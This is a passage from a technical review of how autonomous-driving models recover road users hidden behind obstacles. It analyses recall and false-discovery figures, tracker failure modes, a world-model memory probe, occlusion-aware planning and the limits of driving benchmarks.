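| 0–2 s | 0.307 | 0.401 | 0.62 | 0.85 | about 410 |
| 2–4 s | 0.230 | 0.330 | 0.53 | 0.89 | about 480 |
| 4–6 s | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.35 | 0.98 | about 1,750 |

The model finds 62 of every 100 road users hidden for up to two seconds. 15% of its hypotheses are correct, so it makes about 410 to find those 62, and about 350 are false. When road users have been hidden for four to six seconds, it finds 35 of every 100, and 2% of its roughly 1,750 hypotheses are correct.

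The conversion assumes that both rates come from the same confidence cut-off, which Papais and colleagues do not give. The last total could be anywhere between 1,400 and 2,300, because a false discovery rate rounded to 0.98 may be anything from 0.975 to 0.985.

The jump in the last row may also have little to do with ageing memories, because Papais and colleagues may have counted the same false hypotheses in all three rows. Of the positions that the labelling software generated, 43% belong to the first row, 33% to the second and 24% to the third. If the false hypotheses were the same in each row, then with those shares and the reported recall, a rate of 0.85 in the first row would lead to 0.90 in the second and 0.95 in the third, because there are fewer road users to find. The reported rates are 0.89 and 0.98. The fall in recall is better evidence that the model loses people over time, because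 it is known how long each real road user was occluded.

Most of the false hypotheses probably have low confidence. If recall never exceeds 0.35, the nuScenes rules limit average precision to (0.35 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.28. A score of 0.219 under that limit would require about 80% of the model's more confident hypotheses to be correct. The argument is rough because mAP averages over classes and tolerances and the recall figure may not. But it suggests that a stricter confidence cut-off would remove many false hypotheses and relatively few correct ones. Papais and colleagues don't publish the curve that would show how many.

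### Why recall falls while the tolerance widens

The matching tolerance grows with the time hidden, which should make an old estimate easier to match, but only if the model still reports something near the road user. BeyondSight lowers the confidence of the queries it carries over from earlier frames, so a road user can drop below the cut-off at each half-second update. The midpoints of the first and last rows are eight updates apart, and losing 7% of the remaining road users at each update would be enough to reduce recall from 0.62 to 0.35.

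The tolerance also depends on how the road user was actually moving when last observable. For a pedestrian who was standing still, it grows by only 0.26 metres per second, so a standard tolerance of 2 metres becomes 3.3 metres after five seconds. If the model treated a slight sway as walking at 1 m/s, its position estimate is 5 metres off by then and counts as a miss.

The tolerance for fast cars becomes so wide that it hides growing errors. Between the second row and the third, recall drops by a third while mAP barely changes, from 0.230 to 0.219. The detection score drops much further. Subtracting mAP's half of the score leaves the part for the accuracy of the matched boxes, which falls from 0.215 to 0.117 out of a possible 0.5. Either the model's estimates of position, heading or speed are much worse for the road users it still finds after four seconds, or recall for some classes fell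 below 10%, in which case the rules set the errors for those classes to the maximum.

### Why the standard scores do not suffer

Papais and colleagues state that BeyondSight adds no false positives under the standard nuScenes rules. This can be consistent with a false discovery rate of 0.85 or more, because mAP ranks hypotheses by confidence and false ones at the bottom hardly affect it. If a model correctly reports 60 of 100 visible cars and then adds 1,000 false ones with lower confidence, its mAP stays almost the same. The standard test may also have left out the hypotheses that the model marked as unobservable.

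Either way, an unchanged mAP doesn't show that the planner receives a list free of false hypotheses. The part of BeyondSight that predicts motion and plans the route stores the 50 top-ranked road users from each of the last four frames. In a crowded scene, false hypotheses could displace real road users from this store. Papais and colleagues describe leftover hypotheses as occasional and low-confidence, and expect a later filter to remove them. Low confidence is consistent with the mAP figures, but "occasional" is hard to reconcile with the false discovery rate.

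### How individual estimates fail

When a tracker deletes a hidden road user's track too early, the planner treats the space as empty. If a van hides a cyclist for three seconds and the tracker deletes the track after one, this error lasts two seconds, and the tracker then has to estimate the cyclist's speed from scratch. *SimpleTrack* (2021) reports that an improved matching step in its tracker for 3D detections cut identity switches caused by early deletion by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians. Early deletion still caused 88% and 72% of the remaining switches, mostly after a long occlusion or a temporary exit from view.

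If the tracker keeps the track, the estimated position can drift along the old heading. Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s round a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres when a bus hides them. After three seconds they have ridden 15 metres along the curve, but a straight-line estimate is 7.3 metres from their true position. A lane map would prevent most of this error, because the cyclist was following the lane.

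A map doesn't help when someone changes direction out of sight. If a pedestrian walks behind a van at 1.4 m/s, turns round after one second and walks back, they are 2.8 metres behind their last observed position after four seconds. An estimate that assumes they kept walking at the same velocity puts them 5.6 metres ahead of that position, so it is off by 8.4 metres and has the wrong direction of travel. Papais and colleagues list hidden stops, hidden turns and drift after more than six seconds among BeyondSight's failure cases. Their results stop at six seconds and their labels mostly assume continuous motion, so the table probably understates both problems.

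A ghost is a hypothesis that remains after the road user has gone. For example, a car turns into a driveway behind a parked truck, but its hypothesis continues towards the junction at 8 m/s, and the ego vehicle waits for a car that never arrives. If the model instead predicts that the car will stop behind the truck, the ego vehicle waits until the truck moves or the hypothesis expires.

Duplicates can come from a training loss that does not reward near misses, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues corrected in MatchInformer. Suppose a hidden car is at one grid point with four neighbours, and the loss weights the occupied point 50 times as heavily as an empty one. If the network gives all five points a 5% chance of being occupied, the loss is about 150. Raising only one neighbour to 90% increases the loss to about 152, so a near miss is penalized more than reporting nothing. Raising all five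 points to 90% reduces it to about 15. With SceneInformer's seven possible paths per point, the planner would then receive 35 paths for one car.

Long occlusions can also produce duplicates even when there is nothing wrong with the loss. If the remembered position has drifted 8 metres by the time the car reappears, the detector may start a new hypothesis for the car while the old one stays behind the truck.

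The last failure is assigning the wrong identity when a road user reappears. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* illustrates five occlusions in drone video of traffic. Four vehicles kept their identities after a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof hid them. The fifth, hidden for 50 frames, received a new one. A new identity mainly means that the tracker loses the vehicle's motion history. A swapped identity can be more dangerous. If one car is still behind a truck when a similar car pulls out from the same place, the tracker may mistake the second car for the first. It then marks the hidden car as found and stops searching for it.

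*Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a possible warning sign of identity switches in trackers that, like BeyondSight, carry a query for each object. The query tends to change abruptly just before the switch. On DanceTrack, a set of dance videos, the average change between frames was 2.88 before a switch and 1.24 at stable moments. When one moment of each kind was compared, the change was larger before the switch 83.5% of the time. The analysis covers only objects that the tracker was still detecting correctly, so the sign may appear too late for a car already hidden.

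Recall and the false discovery rate register these failures differently.

| Failure | Counts as a miss? | Counts as a false hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Early deletion | yes | no |
| Drift or hidden manoeuvre, beyond the tolerance | yes | yes |
| Ghost | no | yes |
| Duplicate | no | yes, once for each extra copy |
| Wrong identity in the right place | no | no |

If an extrapolated label for the car in the driveway also carries on to the junction, however, the ghost counts as a correct recovery.

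### Position failures in synthetic scenes

Paudel and colleagues illustrate five types of position failure that occur when iSEE, their model trained without labels, loses track of hidden objects. The scenes come from LA-CATER, which contains rendered geometric objects and no traffic.

| Failure | What happened | Closest case in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong way | the estimate moved to the wrong place | drift, or a hidden turn |
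| Phantom motion | the estimate moved while the object stayed still | a parked car with a false speed |
| Frozen | the estimate stayed still while the object moved | a waiting car that drives off |
| Wrong object | the model was not following the object when the occlusion began | an identity error before the occlusion |
| Wrong size | the predicted box was too small to overlap the true one | none in nuScenes, which compares centres |

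The first three show that an estimate can move too much or too little while the object is hidden. Always moving the estimate causes phantom motion, while always holding it still causes frozen estimates. The wrong-object failure shows that some losses start before the occlusion, so a better memory can't fix them. The test could not reveal ghosts because it scores only objects that come back into view.

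Identity errors also occurred during the occlusion. In two scenes with a moving camera, iSEE marked the object as visible again too early and attached its memory to something else. Its memory can also attach to another object that looks similar.

Longer occlusion alone did not make iSEE's position estimates much worse. With a static camera, its position score fell from 77.1 for occlusions of up to about one second to 76.4 for those longer than about four seconds. Assuming that the object stayed at its last visible position gave scores that fell from 63.9 to 48.1. Much of the difference from BeyondSight probably comes from iSEE's scenes, in which a visible cone often carries the hidden object along.

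### A memory test for video world models

Video world models learn to predict missing or future parts of a scene from large amounts of unlabelled video, but they may not learn from this that hidden objects still exist. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a characteristic failure of video generators, in which objects vanish behind an obstacle and re-emerge in impossible positions.

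*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, October 2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, keeps an internal representation of a hidden object. The model's two main parts are an encoder, which turns video into features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of regions that the encoder did not receive.

The researchers rendered pairs of short videos in which a ball moves along a row. In one the ball continues, and in the other it vanishes. The videos differ only in the strip where the ball would be. The researchers removed that strip from the input, had the predictor fill it in, and compared the result with the encoder's features for each complete video. If the prediction was closer to the video with the ball, the scene counted as "present". The table shows the share of 60 scenes counted as present for one of the three model sizes tested.

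| Seconds since last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Control: no ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Moving ball, after retraining | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The share for a moving ball fell from 0.92 to 0.00 in a single step of 0.27 seconds. The share is based on one yes-or-no choice per scene, so a small shift in the prediction can flip nearly all 60 choices at once, and the drop doesn't mean that the model's own probability fell from 92% to zero. The prediction still contained a trace of the ball, but it was too weak to decide the comparison. On a scale where 0 is the video without the ball and 1 is the video with it, the prediction was at 0.48 after 0.27 seconds and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, while the control was at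 about 0.14 both times.

A simple classifier could detect the ball from the encoder's features every time, and could usually still identify what was in a closed box 3.5 seconds later. The predictor made little use of this information. Xie and Alanwar suggest that it fills a gap mainly using the surrounding image at the same instant. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, as in the model's original training, the model size in the table retained the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes still lost it almost immediately.

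Retraining the predictor on ordinary video, mostly with regions that went missing partway through a clip, also extended the memory to 1.1 seconds, but the predicted ball then tended to freeze. After 0.8 seconds, the prediction in 77% of scenes was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible, and in 18% to one that had kept moving. After training on rendered scenes with boxes, the predictor instead mostly went on predicting the ball for 1.6 seconds even when later frames showed that it was gone. In a vehicle, the same error would mean predicting a road user that is no longer there.

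These results apply only loosely to driving. BeyondSight and SparseDrive don't use V-JEPA 2, and the test scenes show one ball moving at one speed against a tiled background. Several driving planners use related models, but they mostly use the encoder, which did well in the test. *ReDrive* (2026) starts from V-JEPA 2's encoder and trains it further on driving video from nuScenes, nuPlan and an Nvidia dataset. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) also builds its planner on an encoder pretrained this way. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) trains a new predictor on top of frozen encoders, using four front-camera frames and no labels for surrounding traffic. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) makes its predictions depend on the ego vehicle's actions, a type of model that Xie and Alanwar did not test.

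All four papers report planning scores on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A high score doesn't establish that the planner keeps track of hidden cars, since many scenes can be driven well without that ability. The probe gives engineers a reason to check, because an encoder may retain information about a hidden road user that the components depending on the encoder don't use. Running the same paired test on driving scenes, with a truck in place of the missing strip, would show whether this happens.

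### Letting the uncertainty grow

The simplest remedy for drift is to report a larger region as the occlusion lengthens. *VP-EVT* (2026) does this for a robot that follows a person. While the person is hidden, the software extrapolates their position with growing uncertainty, much as a Kalman filter does, and converts the estimate into a map divided by direction and distance. The estimate covers more cells of the map as the uncertainty grows.

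A growing region shows the planner that an old position is unreliable, but a single bell curve still poorly describes the position of a car that may have either driven on or stopped. The growth also makes a ghost worse, because the ghost takes up more of the junction over time. Papais and colleagues name uncertainty-aware memory as future work, so BeyondSight's results don't show how much it would help.

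### Keeping several hypotheses

A model can instead keep the alternatives separate. For the car behind the truck, it might give 60% to "drove on", 30% to "stopped" and 10% to "turned into a side street". *DriveMind* (2026) uses weighted hypotheses like these, but describes them in words rather than as positions in metres. About twice a second, a vision-language model updates each hypothesis and scores how well it fits the new images.

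Over a long occlusion, the set of hypotheses can collapse onto one answer. Software usually detects this with the effective sample size, 1 / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each hypothesis. Three equal weights give 3, while weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 give 1.2, which means the set is effectively little more than one hypothesis. The software then usually draws a new set at random according to the weights. In this example, there is a 73% chance that all three draws are copies of the leading hypothesis, in which case the "stopped" hypothesis would disappear although nothing had contradicted it. DriveMind reduces this risk by comparing the new hypotheses and replacing near-duplicates with different ones.

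*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) protects hypotheses about hidden pedestrians more directly. Suppose one hypothesis has a pedestrian walking behind a van at 1.4 m/s. After a few seconds, the pedestrian should be in view, but the camera detects nobody, so an ordinary filter discards the hypothesis. But a real pedestrian may have waited behind the van. The method therefore returns the hypothesis to its starting state for as long as the hidden area remains unresolved. This prevents early deletion but may leave ghost pedestrians. For a road user seen earlier, resetting would also discard useful information about their movement.

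### Using the movements of others

Papais and colleagues suggest that forecasts that account more for interactions between road users could reduce errors from behaviour changes during occlusion. Suppose a hidden car is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind a visible car that has stopped in the same lane. At constant speed, the hidden car would be 10 metres past the stopped one after three seconds, so it must have braked or changed lanes in that time. A model that takes the visible car into account can correct its estimate before the hidden car reappears.

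There is little evidence that modelling interactions helps. BeyondSight's prior decoder already exchanges information between road users, and recall still falls to 0.35. In tests by Khurana and colleagues, two forecasters designed to model interactions between people did worse than assuming constant velocity, although most of those occlusions were short. Interactions also do not help predict that a driver will turn off or a pedestrian will turn back for reasons unrelated to other road users.

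### Deleting by evidence instead of age

A missed detection should count against a car only if the sensors could have detected it. Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, build this into a tracker. If the chance of detecting an existing car is *P*, each miss changes the odds that it exists as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *P*)

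Suppose the tracker assigns a 90% probability to a car being present, which is odds of 9 to 1. In plain view, with *P* = 0.9, one miss lowers the probability to 47% and a second to 8%. Behind a truck, *P* might be only 0.05, and the probability is still 86% after eight misses. The same rule therefore removes a false track in plain view within two frames but keeps a hidden car for many seconds.

The tracker doesn't know exactly where the truck and the car are. Earlier methods treated the best estimate of each position as certain. Krejčí and colleagues average over the possible positions instead. If there is an 80% chance that the truck covers the car, the expected chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. In their tests on video, the method did better than comparable trackers, but the tests did not measure positions on the road.

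*Building temporally coherent 3D maps with VGGT for memory-efficient Semantic SLAM* (2025) describes a system that uses a similar rule when mapping objects from a moving camera. If measured depth shows that a remembered object's location is in view but the detector finds nothing there, the system lowers its confidence in the object. If the location is out of view, it does not. This suits objects that mostly stay put. A hidden car may move, so the system would have to check its predicted position, which may be wrong.

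Combining the check with several hypotheses deals with part of that problem. Suppose a car that drove on should by now be visible beyond the truck, but the detector finds nothing. If the detector has a 90% chance of detecting a car there and a 5% chance in the hidden places, the weights of the hypotheses change as follows.

| Hypothesis | Before | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on | 60% | 14% |
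| Stopped behind the truck | 30% | 65% |
| Turned into a side street | 10% | 22% |

A tracker with only the first hypothesis would have deleted the car, whereas a tracker with all three keeps it and estimates that it is most likely behind the truck. The relative probability of the last two hypotheses still depends on how often drivers stop or turn off there.

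## What can a safety assessment conclude from recovery scores?

Recovery scores measure how often a model finds hidden road users and how far off its estimates are, but not whether an error would change what the ego vehicle does. That depends on the vehicle's speed, the direction of the error and how the planner uses the estimate, so a model can improve its score without making the vehicle safer.

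### When an error changes the outcome

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a car that has stopped in its lane, just round a bend and out of sight. The ego vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m

If the model places the car 20 metres ahead, the ego vehicle seems to have 2.5 metres to spare if it brakes at once. With a positional error of 3 metres, the car could really be 17 metres ahead, and braking at once would not prevent a collision. The same error could also mean that the car is 23 metres ahead, in which case the ego vehicle would stop earlier than it had to.

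The matching tolerance can be much larger than this margin. For a car last observed at 10 m/s and hidden for four seconds, Papais and colleagues widen a 2-metre tolerance to at least 9.8 metres. An estimate of 20 metres would count as a match even if the car were only 10.2 metres ahead, and the ego vehicle would still be travelling at 7.6 m/s when it reached the car.

The margin changes quickly with speed.

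| Ego speed | Stopping distance | Room to spare before a car 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.6 m | 14.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 12.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 24.0 m | none (4 m short) |

An error of 9.8 metres is harmless at 5 m/s, but at 12 m/s even a perfect estimate comes too late. A planner can therefore choose a speed based on the largest possible error. If the estimate may place the road user up to 10 metres too far away, the vehicle has to be able to stop within 10 metres, which limits it to 7.2 m/s. If the error is guaranteed to be no more than 5 metres, the limit rises to 9.1 m/s.

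At a junction, which errors in an oncoming car's estimated position are dangerous depends on what the ego vehicle plans to do. If it plans to turn in front of the car, it is at risk if the car is closer than estimated. If it plans to turn just after the car has passed, it is at risk if the car is further back than estimated. A safety assessment therefore needs the direction of the errors and separate results for situations in which the hidden road user could affect the plan, but Papais and colleagues report neither.

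### Missed cars and needless braking

A planner that receives an uncertain hypothesis has to weigh two mistakes. If the hypothesis has probability *p* of being a real road user, braking is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of ignoring a real road user > (1 − *p*) × cost of braking for a ghost

BeyondSight's false discovery rate for short occlusions is 0.85, so the probability *p* that a reported road user is real averages 0.15. Stopping for these reports is therefore justified only if ignoring a real road user is at least 5.7 times as bad as stopping needlessly. For the longest occlusions, the false discovery rate is 0.98 and the factor rises to 49.

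Most missed road users don't cause a collision, because the hidden car has to be on a conflicting path and the ego vehicle has to be unable to stop once the car reappears. If there are 49 needless stops for each real hidden car, and one miss in 1,000 ends in a collision, a collision has to be at least 49,000 times as bad as a needless stop to justify braking for every such hypothesis. A planner can do better by using each hypothesis's confidence and position, but it still needs an estimate of how often a miss leads to harm, which recovery scores don't provide.

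Excessive caution can also cause collisions. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three simulated crashes of VAD, a planner that works directly from camera images. In one, VAD accelerated too slowly on a straight road and a car hit it from behind. In another, it hesitated while competing for a lane, and a car approaching from the right rear hit it. The third happened during an overcautious left turn across oncoming traffic. The other cars in this simulator follow recorded paths and can't brake, so real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes. These examples illustrate the risk but don't show how common it is.

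### Does recovery improve planning?

Papais and colleagues tested BeyondSight's planner on recorded nuScenes drives. At each moment the planner proposes a path for the next three seconds. The trajectory error is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took, and the collision rate is the share of proposed paths that would hit another road user. BeyondSight had an error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.08% for SparseDrive.

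In 600 samples selected because a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the planned path over four seconds, the error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08.

The paper gives no unit for those last two figures. Its main planning results are in per cent, and 0.163% of 600 is 0.98, while 0.08% is 0.48. The apparent halving would then rest on about one collision against half of one. (Fractions are possible because the rate is an average over one, two and three seconds, so a path that collides only in the third second counts for less.)

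The figures are almost certainly percentages, unless the smaller test counted collisions with hidden road users that the main test ignored. If they were proportions, they would mean 98 collisions against 48, which would be strong evidence. But the 600 samples come from a validation set of about 6,000 frames, so 98 collisions alone would give that set a collision rate of 1.6%, twenty times the 0.08% reported for SparseDrive.

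A sample of 600 is too small to measure rates this low. Even with no collisions, it would only rule out rates above about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and that assumes neighbouring frames are independent.

The reduction in trajectory error has stronger statistical support, but its link to hidden road users is less clear. The error fell by 12.5% in the high-occlusion samples and by 11.5% overall. If better recovery were the main cause, one would expect a larger difference between the two figures.

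The tests of partial versions provide better support. Adding the memory components with the standard labels left the error at 0.60 to 0.61 metres, and using the new labels without the memory left it at 0.61. With both, the error fell step by step to 0.54 as the model found more hidden road users, although Papais and colleagues had not changed the planner. Replacing the image network with a larger one reduced the error by only 0.01 metres. Recovery and planning therefore seem to improve together, but each result comes from a single training run, and the 7-centimetre improvement measures closeness to a human driver's path, not safety.

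### Why a replayed drive cannot show the reaction

The nuScenes test is open-loop, so the planner's decisions have no effect on what happens next. If BeyondSight plans to brake for the car behind the truck, the next images still come from the recording vehicle, which followed its human driver's choices. The test can't show whether the braking came early enough, or whether waiting would have given the ego vehicle a better view. It also can't show a ghost holding the vehicle at a junction for ten seconds, because every new frame puts the vehicle back on the human driver's route.

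In a closed-loop test, the vehicle moves as the planner decides and the simulator produces the matching sensor data. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same planners. VAD had a smaller trajectory error than UniAD, another end-to-end planner (0.89 against 1.08 metres), but completed only 35% of its routes successfully, against UniAD's 47%. Very large differences in error did correspond to differences in success rate. AD-MLP, which uses only the ego vehicle's past motion, had an error of 8.36 metres and a success rate of 1%. The gap in error between BeyondSight and SparseDrive is much smaller than that between VAD and UniAD, so it does not establish which would drive better.

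### Two warnings about benchmarks

DriveE2E contains 800 traffic scenes recorded by cameras mounted high above 15 junctions in Beijing. The scenes therefore include road users that a car at street level could not have seen. To measure the effect of including them, Yu and colleagues deleted every road user that never appeared in the ego vehicle's cameras along its original route, then tested the planners again. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

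| Planner | All road users | Unseen vehicles removed | All unseen road users removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 62.29 | 64.17 | 65.89 |
| UniAD | 77.62 | 76.80 | 78.49 |
| AD-MLP | 29.01 | 29.87 | 29.57 |
| TCP | 48.47 | 47.53 | 46.66 |

Three of the four planners scored higher with all the unseen road users removed. Yu and colleagues conclude that scenes built from a single car's sensors make driving look easier than it is. VAD's gain of 3.6 points supports this, but the other changes are under 2 points and could be due to chance, since there is no measure of variation between runs. The deleted road users were never visible on the original route, so the test provides little evidence about memory. It does show that a planner that ignores hidden road users can score too high on a benchmark that leaves them out.

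The second warning comes from *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), which replaces the current camera images in a planner called DrivoR with memories of earlier drives through the same place. The planner also receives its own speed and route command. The memories can record the road layout and where traffic is usually dense, but not who is there now. The altered planner therefore has no information about current road users, hidden or visible, except what can be inferred from its own motion.

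| Benchmark score | Cameras | Earlier drives only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On HUGSIM-nuScenes, a closed-loop test, the planner without cameras scored within about 4 points of the one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues suggest this is because the test's 87 scenarios derive from only 12 routes, most of them straight. If a planner can do almost as well without observing any traffic, its score can't show whether it remembers a car behind a truck. The same is true of NAVSIM, which has been used to evaluate several planners built on video world models. Bench2Drive and the RealEngine test are more demanding because the planner has to deal with other road users, so an improvement on either would be more informative.

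### Hidden hazards with controlled timing

In a recorded scene, each hidden hazard appears at a fixed time, so researchers can't vary how much warning the vehicle gets. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets them vary it by inserting a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded Waymo traffic. Researchers specify when the hazard first becomes visible and when it would reach the ego vehicle. The interval between these times is the reaction window.

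To keep these times independent of the planner under test, a simple rule-based driver first drives the route. If it reaches the chosen conflict point at 6 seconds and the researchers want a 2-second window, the hazard must come into view at 4 seconds. The software works backwards from the conflict to the first point on the hazard's route that would be visible at that time, then finds a hidden starting place from which the hazard can pass both points on schedule. A learned motion model fills in the rest of the movement, and the software rejects paths that would be visible too early or exceed motion limits. Between 90.1% and 96.6% of the valid paths met both times to within 0.2 seconds, depending on the type of road user. For vehicles, the software found a suitable hidden start for only 13.4% of requests.

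The software then tries up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres in each scene. If one of them avoids the hazard after it comes into view, the scene is "Reactive". If a manoeuvre works only with earlier knowledge of the hazard, the scene is "Anticipatory". Recovery matters most in Anticipatory scenes, because none of these manoeuvres avoids the hazard once the sensors detect it.

Ma and colleagues ran each planner twice, once with the hazard hidden and once with the obstacles transparent to its sensors. The second run amounts to perfect recovery, so the difference between the runs is the most a planner could gain from recovery. The table covers 61 Anticipatory scenes with pedestrians. The last column is the median distance travelled in four seconds with the pedestrian removed.

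| Planner | Collisions, pedestrian hidden | Collisions, obstacles transparent | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based driver | 100% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| Same, but slower | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
| Same, imagining hidden hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

Perfect knowledge prevented nearly all of the basic driver's collisions but fewer than half of those by PDM-Closed, a planner that compares several candidate paths. It did not help LatentDriver, a learned planner, probably because LatentDriver considers only a limited area around the vehicle, and the pedestrian was often outside it. The benefit of a better recovery model therefore depends on the planner that uses it, so an assessment has to test the two together.

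Comparing hidden and transparent runs can also overstate the role of occlusion in collisions. In a separate test with PDM-Closed, 56 collisions happened only when the hazard was hidden. In 35 of them, the vehicle could still have avoided the hazard after it came into view. Either better recovery or a faster reaction would have helped in those cases.

Collision rates also depend on the length of the reaction window. When Ma and colleagues extended it from one second to three, PDM-Closed's rate of collisions with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, while LatentDriver's rose. In 29 situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with the short window but hit them with the long one. It was about a second ahead of the reference driver in those cases, so it had probably passed the conflict point before the cyclist arrived. Testing only the short window would have made LatentDriver's fast driving look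 like hazard avoidance.

Like DriveE2E, OnCue is limited by surrounding traffic that doesn't react. OnCue's hazards also start out hidden, so the vehicle has no history of them to use. To test recovery, the generator would have to show the road user for a second or two before hiding it. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* tests hidden candidates against past frames but doesn't control both times.

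### One position or every possible position

A planner can rely on a single estimate of where the hidden car is, or it can allow for every position consistent with the history. The left-turn example shows how much this choice affects the decision. The oncoming car was travelling at 12 m/s when it disappeared behind the truck two seconds ago, 50 metres from the crossing point. The truck hides the next 20 metres of the car's path, and the car hasn't reappeared. The limits on its speed, braking and acceleration are the same as before.

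| What the planner allows for | Earliest arrival at the crossing point |
|---|---|
| One estimate: steady braking so far, then constant speed | 3.8 s |
| Everything the history permits | 2.2 s |
| Everything the current view permits, with no history | 1.9 s |
| Everything the history permits, two seconds later | 3.3 s |

In the first row, the car has slowed steadily to 8 m/s and is about to emerge from behind the truck, 30 metres from the crossing point. In the second, it braked hard for 0.6 seconds and then accelerated, reaching the end of the truck at 11.3 m/s. In the third, the planner has no record of the car's speed and must allow for the top speed of 16 m/s.

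If the turn takes three seconds, a planner using the single estimate goes at once, while one using the full set waits. If the car still hasn't appeared two seconds later, even the worst case leaves just enough time to turn, because a car that has stayed hidden for four seconds must have slowed almost to a stop and can't regain much speed. Using the full set therefore delays the turn by at most two seconds in this case. Without the history, the planner would have to keep allowing for the car to arrive in 1.9 seconds, too soon to complete the turn, for as long as the truck blocks the view.

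Planning with the full set makes a safety assessment much less dependent on the weak labels for hidden positions, because it does not require a correct guess about whether the driver braked or drove on. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer describe a planner that accepts a path only if the vehicle could still escape every possible hidden obstacle. The planner prevented all collisions in three simulated junction scenarios, but like the set-based methods described earlier, it relies on accurate sensing and on assumed limits to how other road users move.

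The argument for using a single estimate, or a few estimates with probabilities, is that the worst case is rare. Few drivers brake hard for half a second behind a truck and then accelerate towards a junction, and a vehicle that always waits for them will hold up traffic. A planner that uses the full set must also predict it for future moments, and *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* explains that the predicted set keeps growing because no sensor has yet observed which places will be free. Nyberg and colleagues reduce the resulting caution by planning in branches. The vehicle starts a manoeuvre that suits both a clear and an occupied road, continues if the next observation shows the road is clear, and follows the safe branch if it doesn't.

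In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang and colleagues measured how much progress was lost. In their simulation, pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck at random times, and the ego vehicle has never seen them before. They ran each controller 50 times from each starting point. The table shows results for two of the starting points.

| Controller | 180 m away: time, safe runs | 120 m away: time, safe runs |
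|---|---|---|
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 55.5 s, 100% | 31.4 s, 98% |
| Avoids everywhere a pedestrian could reach | 38.3 s, 94% | 29.2 s, 90% |
| Limits the probability of a collision | 26.9 s, 98% | 23.5 s, 98% |
| Holds its speed | 32.7 s, 100% | 9.3 s, 74% |

The second controller had collisions despite its worst-case reasoning because its model of the ego vehicle's motion was inaccurate. The probabilistic controller was faster and at least as safe as the second, but it was given the distribution from which the simulator drew the pedestrians' arrival times, which a real vehicle would have to estimate. With 50 runs, the difference between 98% and 100% is one collision.

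*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* compared planners on 100 Waymo scenes. The shortest time to a collision averaged about the same for a planner based on reachable positions (4.37 seconds) and one based on SceneInformer's predicted paths (4.32 seconds). The first planner spent less time within three seconds of a collision, at 10.6 frames per scene against 14.4. The paper's own risk map did much better on both measures, at 7.72 seconds and 5.4 frames. But the paper doesn't report how far each planner drove, and driving slowly improves both measures.

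In the OnCue scenes with pedestrians, planning for hypothetical hidden hazards more than halved the distance travelled. Compared with further training on ordinary recordings, training LatentDriver on OnCue's safe manoeuvres cut the collision rate in Reactive scenes from 78.4% to 23.7%. However, it also reduced the distance covered in eight seconds from 71.1 to 58.4 metres and increased the share of tests in which the planner hit other road users from 0.4% to 4.6%.

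A planner can combine the two approaches, using the estimate to choose a comfortable speed and the full set to make sure that an emergency manoeuvre is always available. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest this division, in which better prediction makes the emergency manoeuvre necessary less often. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) also checks a backup manoeuvre against the places that hidden obstacles could occupy. A poor recovery score means more abrupt braking in a system with this kind of backup, but it can mean a collision in one that relies on the estimate alone.

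### What two crash investigations add

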